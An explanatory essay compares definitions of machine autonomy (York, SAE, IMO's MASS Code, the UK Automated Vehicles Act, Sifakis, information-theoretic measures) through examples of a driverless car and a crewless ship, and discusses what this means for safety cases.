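# Does autonomy exclude external influence? Definitions of machine autonomy and the safety of vehicles and ships

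## The question and the terms it turns on

Machine autonomy is the capacity of a machine to carry out a task without someone directing each step. People use the term for driverless cars, crewless ships, inspection robots and spacecraft. Engineers, standards bodies and legislators have defined it differently, and much of the disagreement is about what the machine must be free from. Dictionaries use phrases such as "freedom from influence and control". The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who assess robots, keeps only freedom from human control and deliberately omits "influence". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the six levels of driving automation, lists both "autonomous" and "control" as deprecated terms.

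### Two encounters

A car with nobody at the wheel is driving through a town by day and approaches a crossing on a green light. A pedestrian looking at a phone steps off the kerb. The car's cameras and laser scanner detect the movement, the software calculates that the two paths will meet, and the car brakes. By the time the pedestrian reaches the far side, the light has turned red, so the car stays stopped.

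Suppose a cargo ship with no crew on board is crossing a busy strait. Its radar shows another ship drawing closer on a constant bearing, so the two will collide if neither turns. Here the collision rules require the crewless ship to give way. It turns to starboard, passes behind the other ship and returns to its course. A person in a control centre ashore watches on a screen and does nothing. Few fully crewless ships sail today, though successful trials are growing in number, according to *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

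Both machines behaved well because something outside them changed what they did. If the car were sealed off from every outside influence, it would drive into the pedestrian at its set speed. IMO assumes outside influence in its code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which it adopted in May 2026 and printed in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The MASS Code calls for a description of "the external environment that influences its operation", and it gives such a ship no privilege over conventional ones. So if autonomy excludes outside influence, no machine fit for a public road or a shipping lane can have it. Either the dictionary wording has to change or people have to stop calling these machines autonomous.

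### The working vocabulary

Influence, in the broad sense, is any effect that something outside a machine has on what the machine does. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb is an influence. So is a current that pushes a ship sideways, whether or not any sensor registers it.

Control is a narrower term. It means purposeful action on a process to meet an objective, a definition that closely follows IMO's wording. Someone ashore who turns the ship's rudder is clearly exercising control, whereas the pedestrian with the phone had no purpose concerning the car. The exact test is disputed because a pedestrian who deliberately steps out to make the car stop does have such a purpose. For road vehicles, the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines control as control of the vehicle's motion.

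Dependence means needing something outside the machine, such as a radio link or a person's help, to complete a task. A ship that navigates by satellite positioning depends on the satellites, but the satellite operator does not steer it. A machine can also be influenced by something it does not depend on. The pedestrian changed what the car did, but the car did not need the pedestrian for anything.

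Human oversight means that people watch a machine and can correct it, stop it or take over from it. The person ashore could have done any of these but did not. Oversight can therefore be in place for a whole voyage without changing the ship's movements, which is partly why people disagree about whether it reduces autonomy.

A distant person can help a car without driving it, which is called remote assistance. For example, if roadworks close the lane beyond the crossing, the car stops and sends a request to an office miles away. Someone there looks at the camera pictures and replies that the car may go round on the other side, and the car steers itself round. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as information or advice from beyond line of sight, and excludes both driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. The definition does let the distant person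 give the car revised goals, which goes well beyond everyday advice. According to a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2023), a car can ask for guidance when it meets circumstances that exceed its design capabilities, and the guidance comes "without direct control of the vehicle".

Remote operation means that a person steers from a distance, as when an operator ashore takes the helm to bring a ship into harbour. For cars this is usually called remote driving, and BSI counts a safety-critical intervention from a distance as part of it. Someone in an office who presses an emergency stop when a pedestrian steps out therefore seems to be driving remotely by BSI's definition, even though she hasn't steered the car.

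An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work, including place, weather and traffic. The car's might be one town centre, by day, except in heavy rain. For ships, IMO includes limits such as a maximum wind speed and wave height, as well as internal events such as a component failure. When a ship can no longer operate within its limits, it enters a fallback state that its designers chose in advance, such as slowing down and holding position clear of traffic.

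A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the car, the top claim might be that it can carry passengers in that town centre by day with an acceptably low risk of injury. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car detects people stepping off kerbs early enough to stop, and each needs evidence from tests, simulations or hazard analysis. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, uses the broader term "assurance case", since the same kind of argument can be made about security or another property. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the safety case as the most widely used approach for developing safety-critical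 autonomous systems.

### Five kinds of outside input

"Influence" covers many inputs, and the term is easier to use once these are separated. The two encounters, with a few additions, include five kinds of input.

| Kind of input | Car at the crossing | Ship in the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | Wet tarmac lengthens the braking distance | A current pushes the hull off its course |
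| Behaviour of other agents | The pedestrian steps off the kerb | The other ship closes on a steady bearing |
| Rules and official instructions | The light turns red | The collision rules require the ship to give way |
| Help or orders from the machine's own operators | A remote assistant approves a way round the roadworks | The operator ashore takes the helm |
| Hostile inputs | Someone alters a road sign so that the software misreads it | Someone transmits false satellite positions |

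This sorting depends on where an input comes from and what standing its sender has, not on its physical form. If the ship receives a radio message telling it to stop, the message is an order if the ship's own operator sent it, an official instruction if a vessel traffic service (a shore station that organises shipping in busy waters) sent it, and an attack if a forger sent it. IMO lists vessel traffic services, along with ports and pilots, as third parties who engage with the ship without taking part in its operation. The message and the ship's response could be identical in all three cases, so any claim that one of these messages reduces the ship's autonomy and another does not must rest on something other than the effect on the ship.

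The boundaries between these kinds of external influence are not sharp. In a discussion of robots that inspect railway lines, Abeywickrama and colleagues name trespassers as an outside factor that human-operated systems can often manage more effectively. A trespasser who wanders across the robot's path is another agent, while one who blocks the robot to steal it is a hostile input, and the robot's sensors may not detect the difference until late. The distinction still matters for a safety case because the two require different evidence. Figures on how often people wander onto a line are little help in predicting what a determined thief will do. IMO lists cyber incidents, along with fire and component damage, among the hazards that a ship's risk assessment has to cover.

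People can also draw a machine's boundary in different places. In Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle's "equipment" includes electronic equipment outside the vehicle that interacts with the equipment inside it. On a literal reading, a computer in a distant data centre that exchanges data with the car is part of the car's equipment, and so perhaps is a traffic light that transmits its colour by radio. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025), a space engineering paper, draws the boundary much further in. It places machines on a scale from dependence to independence, along which a machine gradually becomes independent even of its own system design and the knowledge its makers gave it. On this scale, even a program on board can count as something to be free from. Two people who agree that autonomy means freedom from external control could therefore still disagree about whether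 a particular vehicle is autonomous, because they disagree about what is external to it.

### Three widths of exclusion

Definitions of autonomy differ in how much external influence they exclude. Those that exclude the least, such as York's, exclude only human control or something close to it. More recently, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (2026) defines an autonomous system as one "able to take actions with little or no human supervision". A person can supervise without controlling, as the person watching the ship did, and "little or no" allows some of either. But both definitions exclude only human involvement, not the influence of currents, red lights or other traffic.

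A wider definition excludes any external control, whether by a person or a machine. Abeywickrama and colleagues quote one in which a system achieves its goals "while operating independently from external control", alongside a narrower one that rules out only "full, direct human control". The two definitions differ when one machine controls another. Suppose a city installs a computer that sets the speed of every driverless car near the crossing, with no person involved from minute to minute. The cars are still free from direct human control but not from external control.

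The strictest definition of autonomy excludes any external influence, as the dictionary phrase does if read literally. By this definition, the car loses its autonomy when it brakes for the pedestrian, and the ship loses its autonomy when a current pushes it. Engineers who use the word this way are hard to find. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from another workshop, adopts a framework in which autonomy ranges from a simple task, such as reacting to a sensor reading, to self-sufficiency in a complex environment. Reacting to the outside world is the lowest level of autonomy on this scale, whereas the dictionary phrase would make it a loss of autonomy. But the highest level is self-sufficiency, which suggests that even people who build machines to respond to their surroundings still associate autonomy with independence from those surroundings.

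### Why the choice matters to an assessor

A safety assessment starts from a description of the machine and its setting, and the chosen definition of autonomy can affect what that description includes. Many specifications follow a pattern that Farrell and colleagues call assumption and guarantee, in which the system guarantees some properties provided that others hold. An autonomous car's guarantee that it will stop in time rests on assumptions about outside influences, such as tyre grip, how fast people step off kerbs and how far ahead the cameras have a clear view. An engineer who believed that the car was free from outside influence would have no reason to write these assumptions down. The engineer also has to keep reviewing these assumptions because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out, the surroundings of a deployed system change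 over its lifetime.

Help from people is probably easier to overlook than tyre grip. Suppose that a company calls its car autonomous, meaning that nobody steers it, and writes a safety case that covers only the sensors and software on board. In service, the car calls the remote office several times a day. The assessor has then approved the sensors and software alone, although the car never operates without remote support. The French government's transport directorate, DGITM (2024), states that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, that intervention must be part of the safety demonstration. This rule applies whatever the company calls the car.

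The meaning of "autonomously" can determine whether a vehicle legally counts as self-driving. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if a feature lets it travel autonomously, safely and legally in a given place and circumstances. It travels autonomously if equipment, not an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. If someone in the car at the crossing is watching the road, ready to brake, the car no longer travels autonomously in the statutory sense, even if it brakes for the pedestrian exactly as before. At sea, the MASS Code requires human oversight. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, says this requirement "seems to contradict" the definition of an autonomous ship.

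An assessor could avoid the word "autonomous" and list the outside inputs one by one. SAE International does something similar with its term "automated driving system", which means hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. This definition describes what the system does without specifying what it is free from. But statutes and codes still use "autonomous", so the assessor needs to know what their drafters meant the word to exclude.

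### Four views

There are four main answers to what a machine must be free from:

- A machine is autonomous when it makes its decisions free from human control, however much the rest of the world influences it.
- Autonomy means independence from everything outside the machine, including the links, maps and services that it needs to finish a task.
- Autonomy means setting one's own goals, as opposed to finding a way to reach goals that somebody else has set.
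- Autonomy is always from someone and for some task, so that "the ship is autonomous" is an unfinished sentence until the speaker adds from whom and in doing what.

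## First view: autonomy means deciding without human control

The University of York defines autonomy as "the capability to make decisions free from human control". By this definition, the car at the crossing is autonomous because it braked without anyone telling it to. York omits the word "influence", which appears in the dictionary definition, because it expects a machine's surroundings to affect what the machine does. York's examples are other cars and pedestrians on the road, and other ships at sea.

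Many standards describe a scale that runs from full human control, through shared decisions and handovers, up to "full autonomy". Read strictly, York's definition fits only the top of that scale, but York asks readers to apply it loosely so that it includes machines that share decisions with people. A car that gets advice about roadworks from a remote assistant would presumably still count as autonomous.

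In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give a safety engineering reason for focusing on decisions. Someone who sets out to drive from York to London has only a partly defined goal and fills in the details on the way. A machine making the same journey has to settle those details without the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up. McDermid and colleagues call this the most fundamental challenge in assuring such systems.

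### Which decisions count

York uses "decisions" to mean those that a human might otherwise have taken and that require intelligence, an understanding of the situation and some freedom. Its two examples are stopping at a red light and recognising an object as a person rather than a lamp-post. This meaning is narrower than the one in which all software makes decisions, because any program takes one branch of its code rather than another.

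These are different kinds of decision. Stopping on red is a choice of action, and an easy one once the car has identified the light as red and as applying to its lane. Telling a person from a lamp-post is recognition rather than a choice of action, and human drivers do it without noticing. McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as one that repeatedly senses, understands, decides and acts. For example, taking a barometer reading is sensing, and working out the altitude from it is understanding. York's "decisions" therefore include some of the understanding as well as the deciding. That seems right for safety purposes, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp-post may then choose an action that would be sensible near a lamp-post but could be dangerous near a person.

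York admits that "taken by humans" has no sharp edge, and suggests that a kettle which switches itself off when the water boils might be automatic rather than autonomous. The kettle is a more awkward case than it looks. Before kettles had automatic switches, somebody waited for the boil and took the kettle off the heat, so the kettle's decision is literally one that a human might otherwise have taken. What the kettle doesn't need is any grasp of its situation. York then lists three conditions under which it would generally expect people to say "autonomous":

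- The environment is open, as a public road is, and not closed and well understood.
- The range of options is very large and may have no limit.
- There is considerable uncertainty in assessing the situation, in choosing what to do, or in both.

The kettle meets none of the three conditions, since it responds to one physical quantity, can only stay on or switch off, and faces little uncertainty about the boiling point. The car meets all three because the pedestrian may stop, carry on or turn back, the car can brake at any moment and with any force, and its camera readings may be inaccurate.

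### Responding to surroundings as part of autonomy

York permits outside influence. Several computer scientists go further and include a machine's response to its surroundings in their definition of autonomy, so a machine cut off from every influence would be less autonomous.

Franklin and Graesser (1996) give an early version of this view in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it senses later. The last clause requires a loop between acting and sensing. When a ship turns to starboard, the bearing of another vessel changes, and the ship's radar measures the new bearing. A payroll program has no such loop, because the payslips it prints don't normally alter the data it receives next month. It also fails the "over time" clause, because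 it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again.

Under this definition, a change in surroundings can end a machine's agency. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which is no longer an agent in an environment without light. They express freedom from control in positive terms, saying that the agent "exercises control over its own actions".

A thermostat meets this definition because it senses the temperature and switches the heater, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accept this result, but say that their class is probably too large to be useful until someone adds further requirements. Robotics researchers still use the definition. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022), in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, repeat both it and the point about the thermostat. They also quote a definition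 from the US Defense Science Board that requires a machine to "independently compose and select among different courses of action". A thermostat does not meet this second definition, because it selects between on and off but does not compose courses of action.

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, puts the thermostat firmly on the other side of the line. He defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to variations in its environment. He divides this capacity into five functions, which the car at the crossing can illustrate:

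- Perception interprets what the sensors deliver. The car turns a pattern of pixels and laser returns into "pedestrian, moving left".
- Reflection builds and updates a model of the surroundings, in which the pedestrian now has a position and a speed.
- Goal management chooses which goals matter at the moment, so that avoiding a collision comes before making progress.
- Planning works out how to achieve the chosen goals, for example by braking at a certain rate.
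- Self-adaptation changes behaviour through learning and reasoning. If people often step out at this crossing, the car might start to approach it more slowly.

Sifakis calls a thermostat automated but not autonomous because its goals never change, its readings need no interpretation, and its designers specified its whole decision process in advance. It turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another.

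His account of planning shows how deeply outside influence enters this version of autonomy. He models the environment as a set of states, with two kinds of action that lead from one state to another. The agent triggers the controllable actions, while the uncontrollable ones happen by themselves. Some states are bad and one is the target. A plan is then a set of states that satisfies three requirements:

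1. It contains no bad state.
2. No uncontrollable action leads out of it.
3. By choosing suitable controllable actions, the agent can reach the target.

At the crossing, a collision is the bad state, the far side of the junction is the target, and the pedestrian's next step is an uncontrollable action. A plan to drive on at full speed fails because one step by the pedestrian could lead to a collision. A plan to slow down early enough to stop can succeed whichever way the pedestrian moves. If an engineer deleted the uncontrollable actions from the model, as the dictionary phrase might suggest, the resulting plans would work only when nothing else moves.

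If the model of the environment is finite, an algorithm can compute the complete controller before the machine runs. When the environment is infinite or very complex, the machine must instead plan a short way ahead as it runs. Sifakis compares five machines on this basis. A thermostat has a complete controller. An automatic train shuttle usually has one for safety, but computes some commands during the journey to adapt to its load and keep passengers comfortable. A chess-playing robot, a football-playing robot and a driverless car all plan as they run. The car has the hardest task because the number of other road users keeps changing and traffic rules are difficult to state formally.

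A machine that no human controls can also rely heavily on the human who designed it. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. They give two insects as examples. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, then checks inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and resumes her plan from that point, and she'll do this dozens of times without changing the plan. Nobody controls either insect, but both depend on assumptions that evolution fixed and that their senses can't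 correct.

Russell and Norvig think it reasonable to give a machine some initial knowledge along with the ability to learn, because an agent with no experience would have to act at random. A driverless car that started with no knowledge would hit pedestrians before learning to avoid them. But their view of autonomy still differs from York's definition. The crewless ship gives way because its makers programmed the collision rules into it. If it follows those rules by rote, Russell and Norvig would count its reliance on them against its autonomy, whereas under York's definition, all that matters is whether a human controls the decision.

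The US framework for unmanned systems, ALFUS, rates a machine on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from humans. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, report on workshops that brought together government agencies and their contractors under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sea state, poor light, radio interference and changes that the machine didn't cause can make an environment more complex. The score on each axis is a weighted average of more detailed measurements. Huang and colleagues think that combining the three scores into one number would probably oversimplify.

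Huang and colleagues explain the need for three axes with an example much like York's kettle. A washing machine needs no human interaction during a wash, but that alone doesn't give it a high level of autonomy. Yet the same document uses "autonomy level" to refer to the human-independence axis, with the other two axes providing context. If independence simply meant that nobody intervenes, the washing machine would score well on that axis. Huang and colleagues partly avoid this result by linking human independence to how much a machine can sense, understand and plan for itself, though they concede that how to measure those abilities remains an open issue. ALFUS therefore gives only qualified support to the idea that autonomy consists of responding to surroundings. It treats environmental difficulty mainly as context that an assessor needs to interpret a level of human independence.

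### Whether "automatic" and "autonomous" come apart

York's glossary defines "automatic" as "able to operate independently of human control". McDermid and colleagues begin their article by saying that an autonomous system "can operate independently of human control". Researchers at one university have used almost the same words for two things that the glossary tries to separate. In the glossary, the difference is that an automatic machine operates, while an autonomous one makes decisions. That wording alone doesn't separate the two terms clearly, because all software makes decisions in some sense.

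McDermid and colleagues refine their definition by adding that autonomous systems operate in contexts that are complex, dynamic or only partially observable, and pursue objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. This excludes the kettle, whose objective is completely explicit. It also seems to exclude their own first example, the Docklands Light Railway in London, which they name as an autonomous system that has existed for some time. They describe its environment as well defined and to an extent controlled, with barriers that keep people off the tracks and a signalling system that manages the trains. If moving trains make the railway dynamic, then the thermostat's room is dynamic too. The railway's objective, carrying passengers between fixed stations on a closed track, is also highly explicit. Perhaps the refinement describes only the newer systems, such as cars on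 public roads, that McDermid and colleagues contrast with the railway. In that case it doesn't define the boundary between automatic and autonomous systems.

Whether several familiar machines count as autonomous depends on the definition. Franklin and Graesser classify the thermostat themselves, as does Sifakis. The other entries in the table come from applying each definition's test to the machine.

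| Machine | York's three conditions | Franklin and Graesser's agent | Sifakis's five functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Automatic | Autonomous | Automated, not autonomous |
| Driverless train on a closed track | Automatic | Autonomous | Autonomous in a few respects |
| Chess-playing robot | Unclear | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Driverless car in town | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

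The train counts as partly autonomous in the last column because Sifakis requires an autonomous agent to use at least one of the five functions, and computing commands during the journey looks like planning. The chess robot's classification is unclear because York doesn't specify whether a machine must meet all three conditions. A chessboard is a closed environment, the number of possible games is enormous, and the robot knows the position exactly but not what its opponent will do.

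Another problem with defining autonomy by context is that an autonomous machine must also be able to cope with its environment. If the train's controller were put in charge of a bus on an open road, the bus would crash, and the harder environment would not have made it autonomous. Molina (2026) includes this requirement in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, where he says that a system's degree of autonomy can be judged partly by the diversity of situations in which it works correctly. By his standard, a car that completes journeys without a driver both on a clear highway and in a crowded city centre has more autonomy than one that can manage only the highway.

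It might also seem odd that the same car could be automatic on an empty test track and autonomous on the street outside. This is less of a problem for an assessor because, as McDermid and colleagues point out, a humanoid robot in a care home may be physically the same as one in a factory, while the hazards differ. A buyer who wants to compare two products has more reason to object.

The distinction has a better defence, though neither York nor McDermid and colleagues put it this way. In a closed and well-understood setting, an engineer can list the situations beforehand and choose the response to each. A kettle's designer decided in advance that it should switch off at the boil, so a human controlled that decision. Nobody can write such a list for an open road, so if no person decides at the time, the machine must. On this reading, York's three conditions describe the settings in which designers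 can't settle the decisions in advance, and they follow from the phrase "free from human control". Sifakis's contrast between a complete controller and plans computed on the move and Russell and Norvig's worry about the designer's knowledge both fit this reading.

Machine learning complicates this defence. McDermid and colleagues explain that engineers train such a system on data from which it learns a task, so they don't define its objectives directly. An engineer who selects the training pictures of pedestrians affects every later judgment about pedestrians, but it seems fair to say that the machine makes those judgments. The same car may also contain a hand-written rule that it must never exceed the speed limit, and in that case the designer has made the decision. In most of these machines, designers have probably settled some decisions in advance and left others open.

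So the refinement preserves the distinction as a matter of degree, but it doesn't set a boundary. One way to think about the degree is Molina's "abstraction gap", the distance between what a user asks for and the actions that fulfil the request. A thermostat that has to maintain 21 °C only compares two numbers and switches a heater, whereas a car that has to get someone to the airport must turn the request into thousands of small movements of the wheel and brakes. York doesn't seem to need a boundary either, since it says its safety guidance will reflect the actual difficulties, such as an open environment, whether or not anyone calls the machine autonomous.

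### Control by other machines

Read literally, York's definition implies that driverless cars lose no autonomy when the city computer near the crossing sets their speed. York's commentary implies that they do, because it explains freedom from human control as the machine having both the capability and the authority to make decisions. A car that must accept its speed from elsewhere has no authority over its speed. But someone who copies only the one-line definition into a contract or a standard omits the requirement for authority.

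The terminology volume of NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) has a similar gap. It recognises that an unmanned system may receive its goals from another system as well as from a human operator, and it requires the system to have its own ability to sense, plan, decide and act. But it grades autonomy only by independence from humans, so a drone could take more of its orders from another computer without dropping a level.

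Molina comes closer by defining autonomy as carrying out a task without intervention by the user, where the user can be a person or a machine. In a driverless car, for example, the autopilot that plans the route is the user of the module that steers and brakes. But the city computer that limits the car's speed is still hard to classify. The passenger is the user because they asked for the journey, and the computer appears to belong to the environment, along with the traffic lights.

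*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) keeps the five functions but requires a system to perform them with little or no intervention "from humans or from other systems". A year earlier, Sifakis had mentioned only humans. Under the new wording, control by the city computer clearly counts as intervention. But a traffic light is also another system, and Harel and colleagues expect an autonomous machine to use data from other systems when it perceives its surroundings. Their definition therefore works only if someone can tell data from intervention, and a red light that the car must obey seems to be both.

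## Second view: autonomy means independence from everything outside

A red light seems to be both data and an intervention, but there is no need to distinguish the two if all external influence counts against a machine's autonomy. On this view, a car that obeys traffic lights is less autonomous than one that does not need them. There is a serious argument for this position, although it sounds perverse for a road vehicle.

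*Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) cites a definition of autonomy as the condition of a person or community that sets the law it lives under. A province is not autonomous in this sense if the capital can overrule its parliament, even in years when the capital doesn't do so. By the same reasoning, the cars are not autonomous if the city computer near the crossing can slow any of them at any moment, even if it usually lets them choose their own speeds.

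Dependence on outside systems raises the same doubt about autonomy. If a car gets its map over a radio link and stops when the link fails, the company that runs the link can prevent the car from driving without controlling its steering. SAE International describes a system that relies on outside communication in this way as cooperative rather than autonomous.

People who define autonomy differently still sometimes use the word this way. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe underwater robots that inspect the poles of a pier and have a battery that gives "up to four hours of autonomy", meaning time away from a charger. They also describe a robot that inspects a room with radioactive material. They assume that someone supplies a detailed map of the inspection points, that the robot can reach a charging station outside the room, and that radiation levels stay stable. Nobody drives this robot,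 but it couldn't finish an inspection without the map.

### No outside control, or no outside influence

The moderate form of this view excludes only outside control. Abeywickrama and colleagues took such a definition from a 2015 NASA technology roadmap. Sanchis reports a similar one from the computer scientists Nicholas Jennings and Michael Wooldridge. In their definition, an autonomous agent acts without the direct intervention of humans or other agents and controls its own actions and internal state.

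The "other agents" in the definition include the city computer. The word "direct" allows a car to respond to traffic and still count as autonomous. A pedestrian changes what the car does by appearing in front of its sensors, whereas a computer that overwrites the car's chosen speed bypasses the car's own decision-making. The definition isn't demanding, though. Jennings and Wooldridge count both a thermostat and xbiff, a small program that checks for new mail, as autonomous. Somebody chose the thermostat's target temperature, so "without intervention" presumably means without intervention while the device is running.

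In the strict form of this view, the environment must not determine what the system does. Support for it comes largely from biology and artificial life research. Rosslenbroich (2009), in *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution*, proposes that growing autonomy, in the sense of "emancipation from the environment", characterises major evolutionary innovations. Warm blood, for example, makes an animal less dependent on the weather, so it can hunt on a night too cold for a lizard. But the animal also becomes more dependent on food, because it needs to eat more.

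Collier, in *What is Autonomy?*, says that early theories, such as autopoiesis, even treated autonomous systems as closed to information. Autopoiesis is the idea that a living system continually produces its own parts. Collier himself treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how the system's own organisation compares with its interactions with its surroundings. A car closed to information would be useless, so only a definition that allows degrees has much chance of applying to road vehicles. To use such a definition, an engineer needs a way to measure the degree of autonomy.

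### A measure of independence

In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) offer what they call a tentative measure of autonomy. They consider a system autonomous if its next state depends on its own past and isn't fixed by its environment. They measure this with two quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

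H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(X|Z), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z.

Conditional mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Bertschinger and colleagues define autonomy as

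Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

The score measures how much the system's present state helps predict its next state, for someone who already knows the state of the environment now and for the last m steps.

The formula subtracts one entropy from another. The first is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows only the environment. Biehl and Polani, in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, explain that this term measures "non-heteronomy", where heteronomy means government by something else. If the term is zero, the environment fully determines the next state. The second entropy is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the system's state, and subtracting it removes pure chance. A car that tossed a fair coin at every junction would have 1 bit of non-heteronomy, but all of it would be chance, so the car would score 1 − 1 = 0.

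### Three cars at a traffic light

Suppose that a car is standing at a traffic light. Its stored intention, S, is either to go (1) or to stay (0). The light, E, is either green (1) or red (0). The four combinations are equally likely, so S and E are independent fair bits. S′ is what the car does next, and its score is

I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E)

Each car in this example follows a fixed rule, so anyone who knows both S and E can predict the action exactly, and the second term is zero. The score is then the uncertainty about the action for someone who can see only the light.

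- One car ignores the light and does whatever it intended, so S′ = S. Under either colour it is equally likely to go or stay, so it scores 1 bit.
- A careful car goes only if it intends to and the light is green, so S′ = S AND E. On red it always stays, which leaves no uncertainty. On green it follows its intention, which leaves 1 bit. Each colour shows half the time, so the average is 0.5 bits.
- A third car only copies the light, so S′ = E. Someone who sees the light knows what the car will do, and it scores 0.

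| Car | Score | On red | On green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the light | 1 bit | Goes half the time | Follows its intention |
| Careful | 0.5 bits | Always stays | Follows its intention |
| Copies the light | 0 bits | Always stays | Always goes, even if it intended to stay |

The car that runs red lights scores highest. I don't think an engineer should conclude that the formula is wrong.

The score measures a car's independence from the traffic light, and a car that obeys the law gives up some of that independence. The example shows that the score can't be used as a guide to good driving. A low score would not be a good target either, because the best driver of the three has the middle score. The car that copies the light never runs a red light, but it pulls away on green even when it had planned to stay put.

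The score also depends on how varied the car's behaviour is. A car that never stopped at a light would be the most reckless, yet it would score 0 because it always does the same thing. Albantakis (2021) points out in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that such figures come from observed activity in a particular environment, so they aren't intrinsic properties of the agent. The same car might therefore score differently in another town.

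### Memory and the length of the record

The example uses only the present light, which is the case m = 0. Longer records matter because a machine can store what its sensors pick up. A car might, for example, record the colour of each light and act on it one step late. If successive colours are independent, the present light doesn't help predict the car's next action, so the car scores 1 bit, the same as the car that ignores lights. Adding the previous light to the record (m = 1) lowers its score to 0, which seems right because the car is still only copying the lights.

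If a car follows fixed rules from a known starting state, anyone with a complete record of its surroundings could work out its next move, so it would score 0 however much it had learnt. Russell and Norvig reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because they count learning from experience towards autonomy. Albantakis leaves open whether memories of the environment should raise a system's autonomy or be disregarded. Bertschinger (2009), in a short summary of *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

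Memory has a practical value that the traffic-light example leaves out. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, trained a small neural network to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols. They hid some repetitions from the network at random. The network's own state contributed only a small part of the information about its next state when at most half of the repetitions were hidden, but most of that information when more than half were.

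The researchers then corrupted the visible symbols with a probability of 0.2. Among networks trained with the pattern mostly hidden, those that relied more on their own state tended to cope better with the false symbols. A car faces a similar problem when a lorry blocks its view of a traffic light or a camera misreads the colour. Some independence from the latest observation is useful in such cases, though a three-symbol pattern is much simpler than a road junction.

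### Machines that change their surroundings

So far the light has affected the car but the car hasn't affected the light. Bertschinger and colleagues say that their measure works well when the system can't influence its environment at all. If the system has full control over its environment, they drop the environment from the formula and use

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ)

Suppose, for example, that an ambulance always does what it intends, and carries a transmitter that turns the light green whenever it intends to go and red whenever it intends to stay. Someone who sees the light can then predict the action, so the original measure gives 0. A car that copies the light gets the same score, even though the ambulance controls the light. A* gives the ambulance 1 bit, which is more sensible.

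But an obedient car could produce the same observations. If it forms its intention by looking at the light and then acts on that intention, its intention, the light and its action all match, just as they do for the ambulance, so both formulas give the two vehicles identical scores. Bertschinger and colleagues recognise that the correlations don't show whether the system or the environment caused them. For cases where the structure of the interaction is known, they define a "causal" measure to resolve this ambiguity. It is based on intervening instead of only watching. For example, if an engineer forces the light to red, the obedient car stops and the ambulance drives on.

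In a second experiment, Ingel and colleagues applied A* to an agent that could affect its surroundings. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid. It received a reward for reaching food, which appeared in the corners, and a small penalty for each move. The researchers defined its internal state as the corners it was heading for. As with the traffic light, doing the task well reduced independence. The autonomy score fell as training approached the best possible policy, perhaps because that policy allowed fewer choices. When food seldom vanished before the agent arrived, the best policy was always to go after it, so the food's location determined where the agent went.

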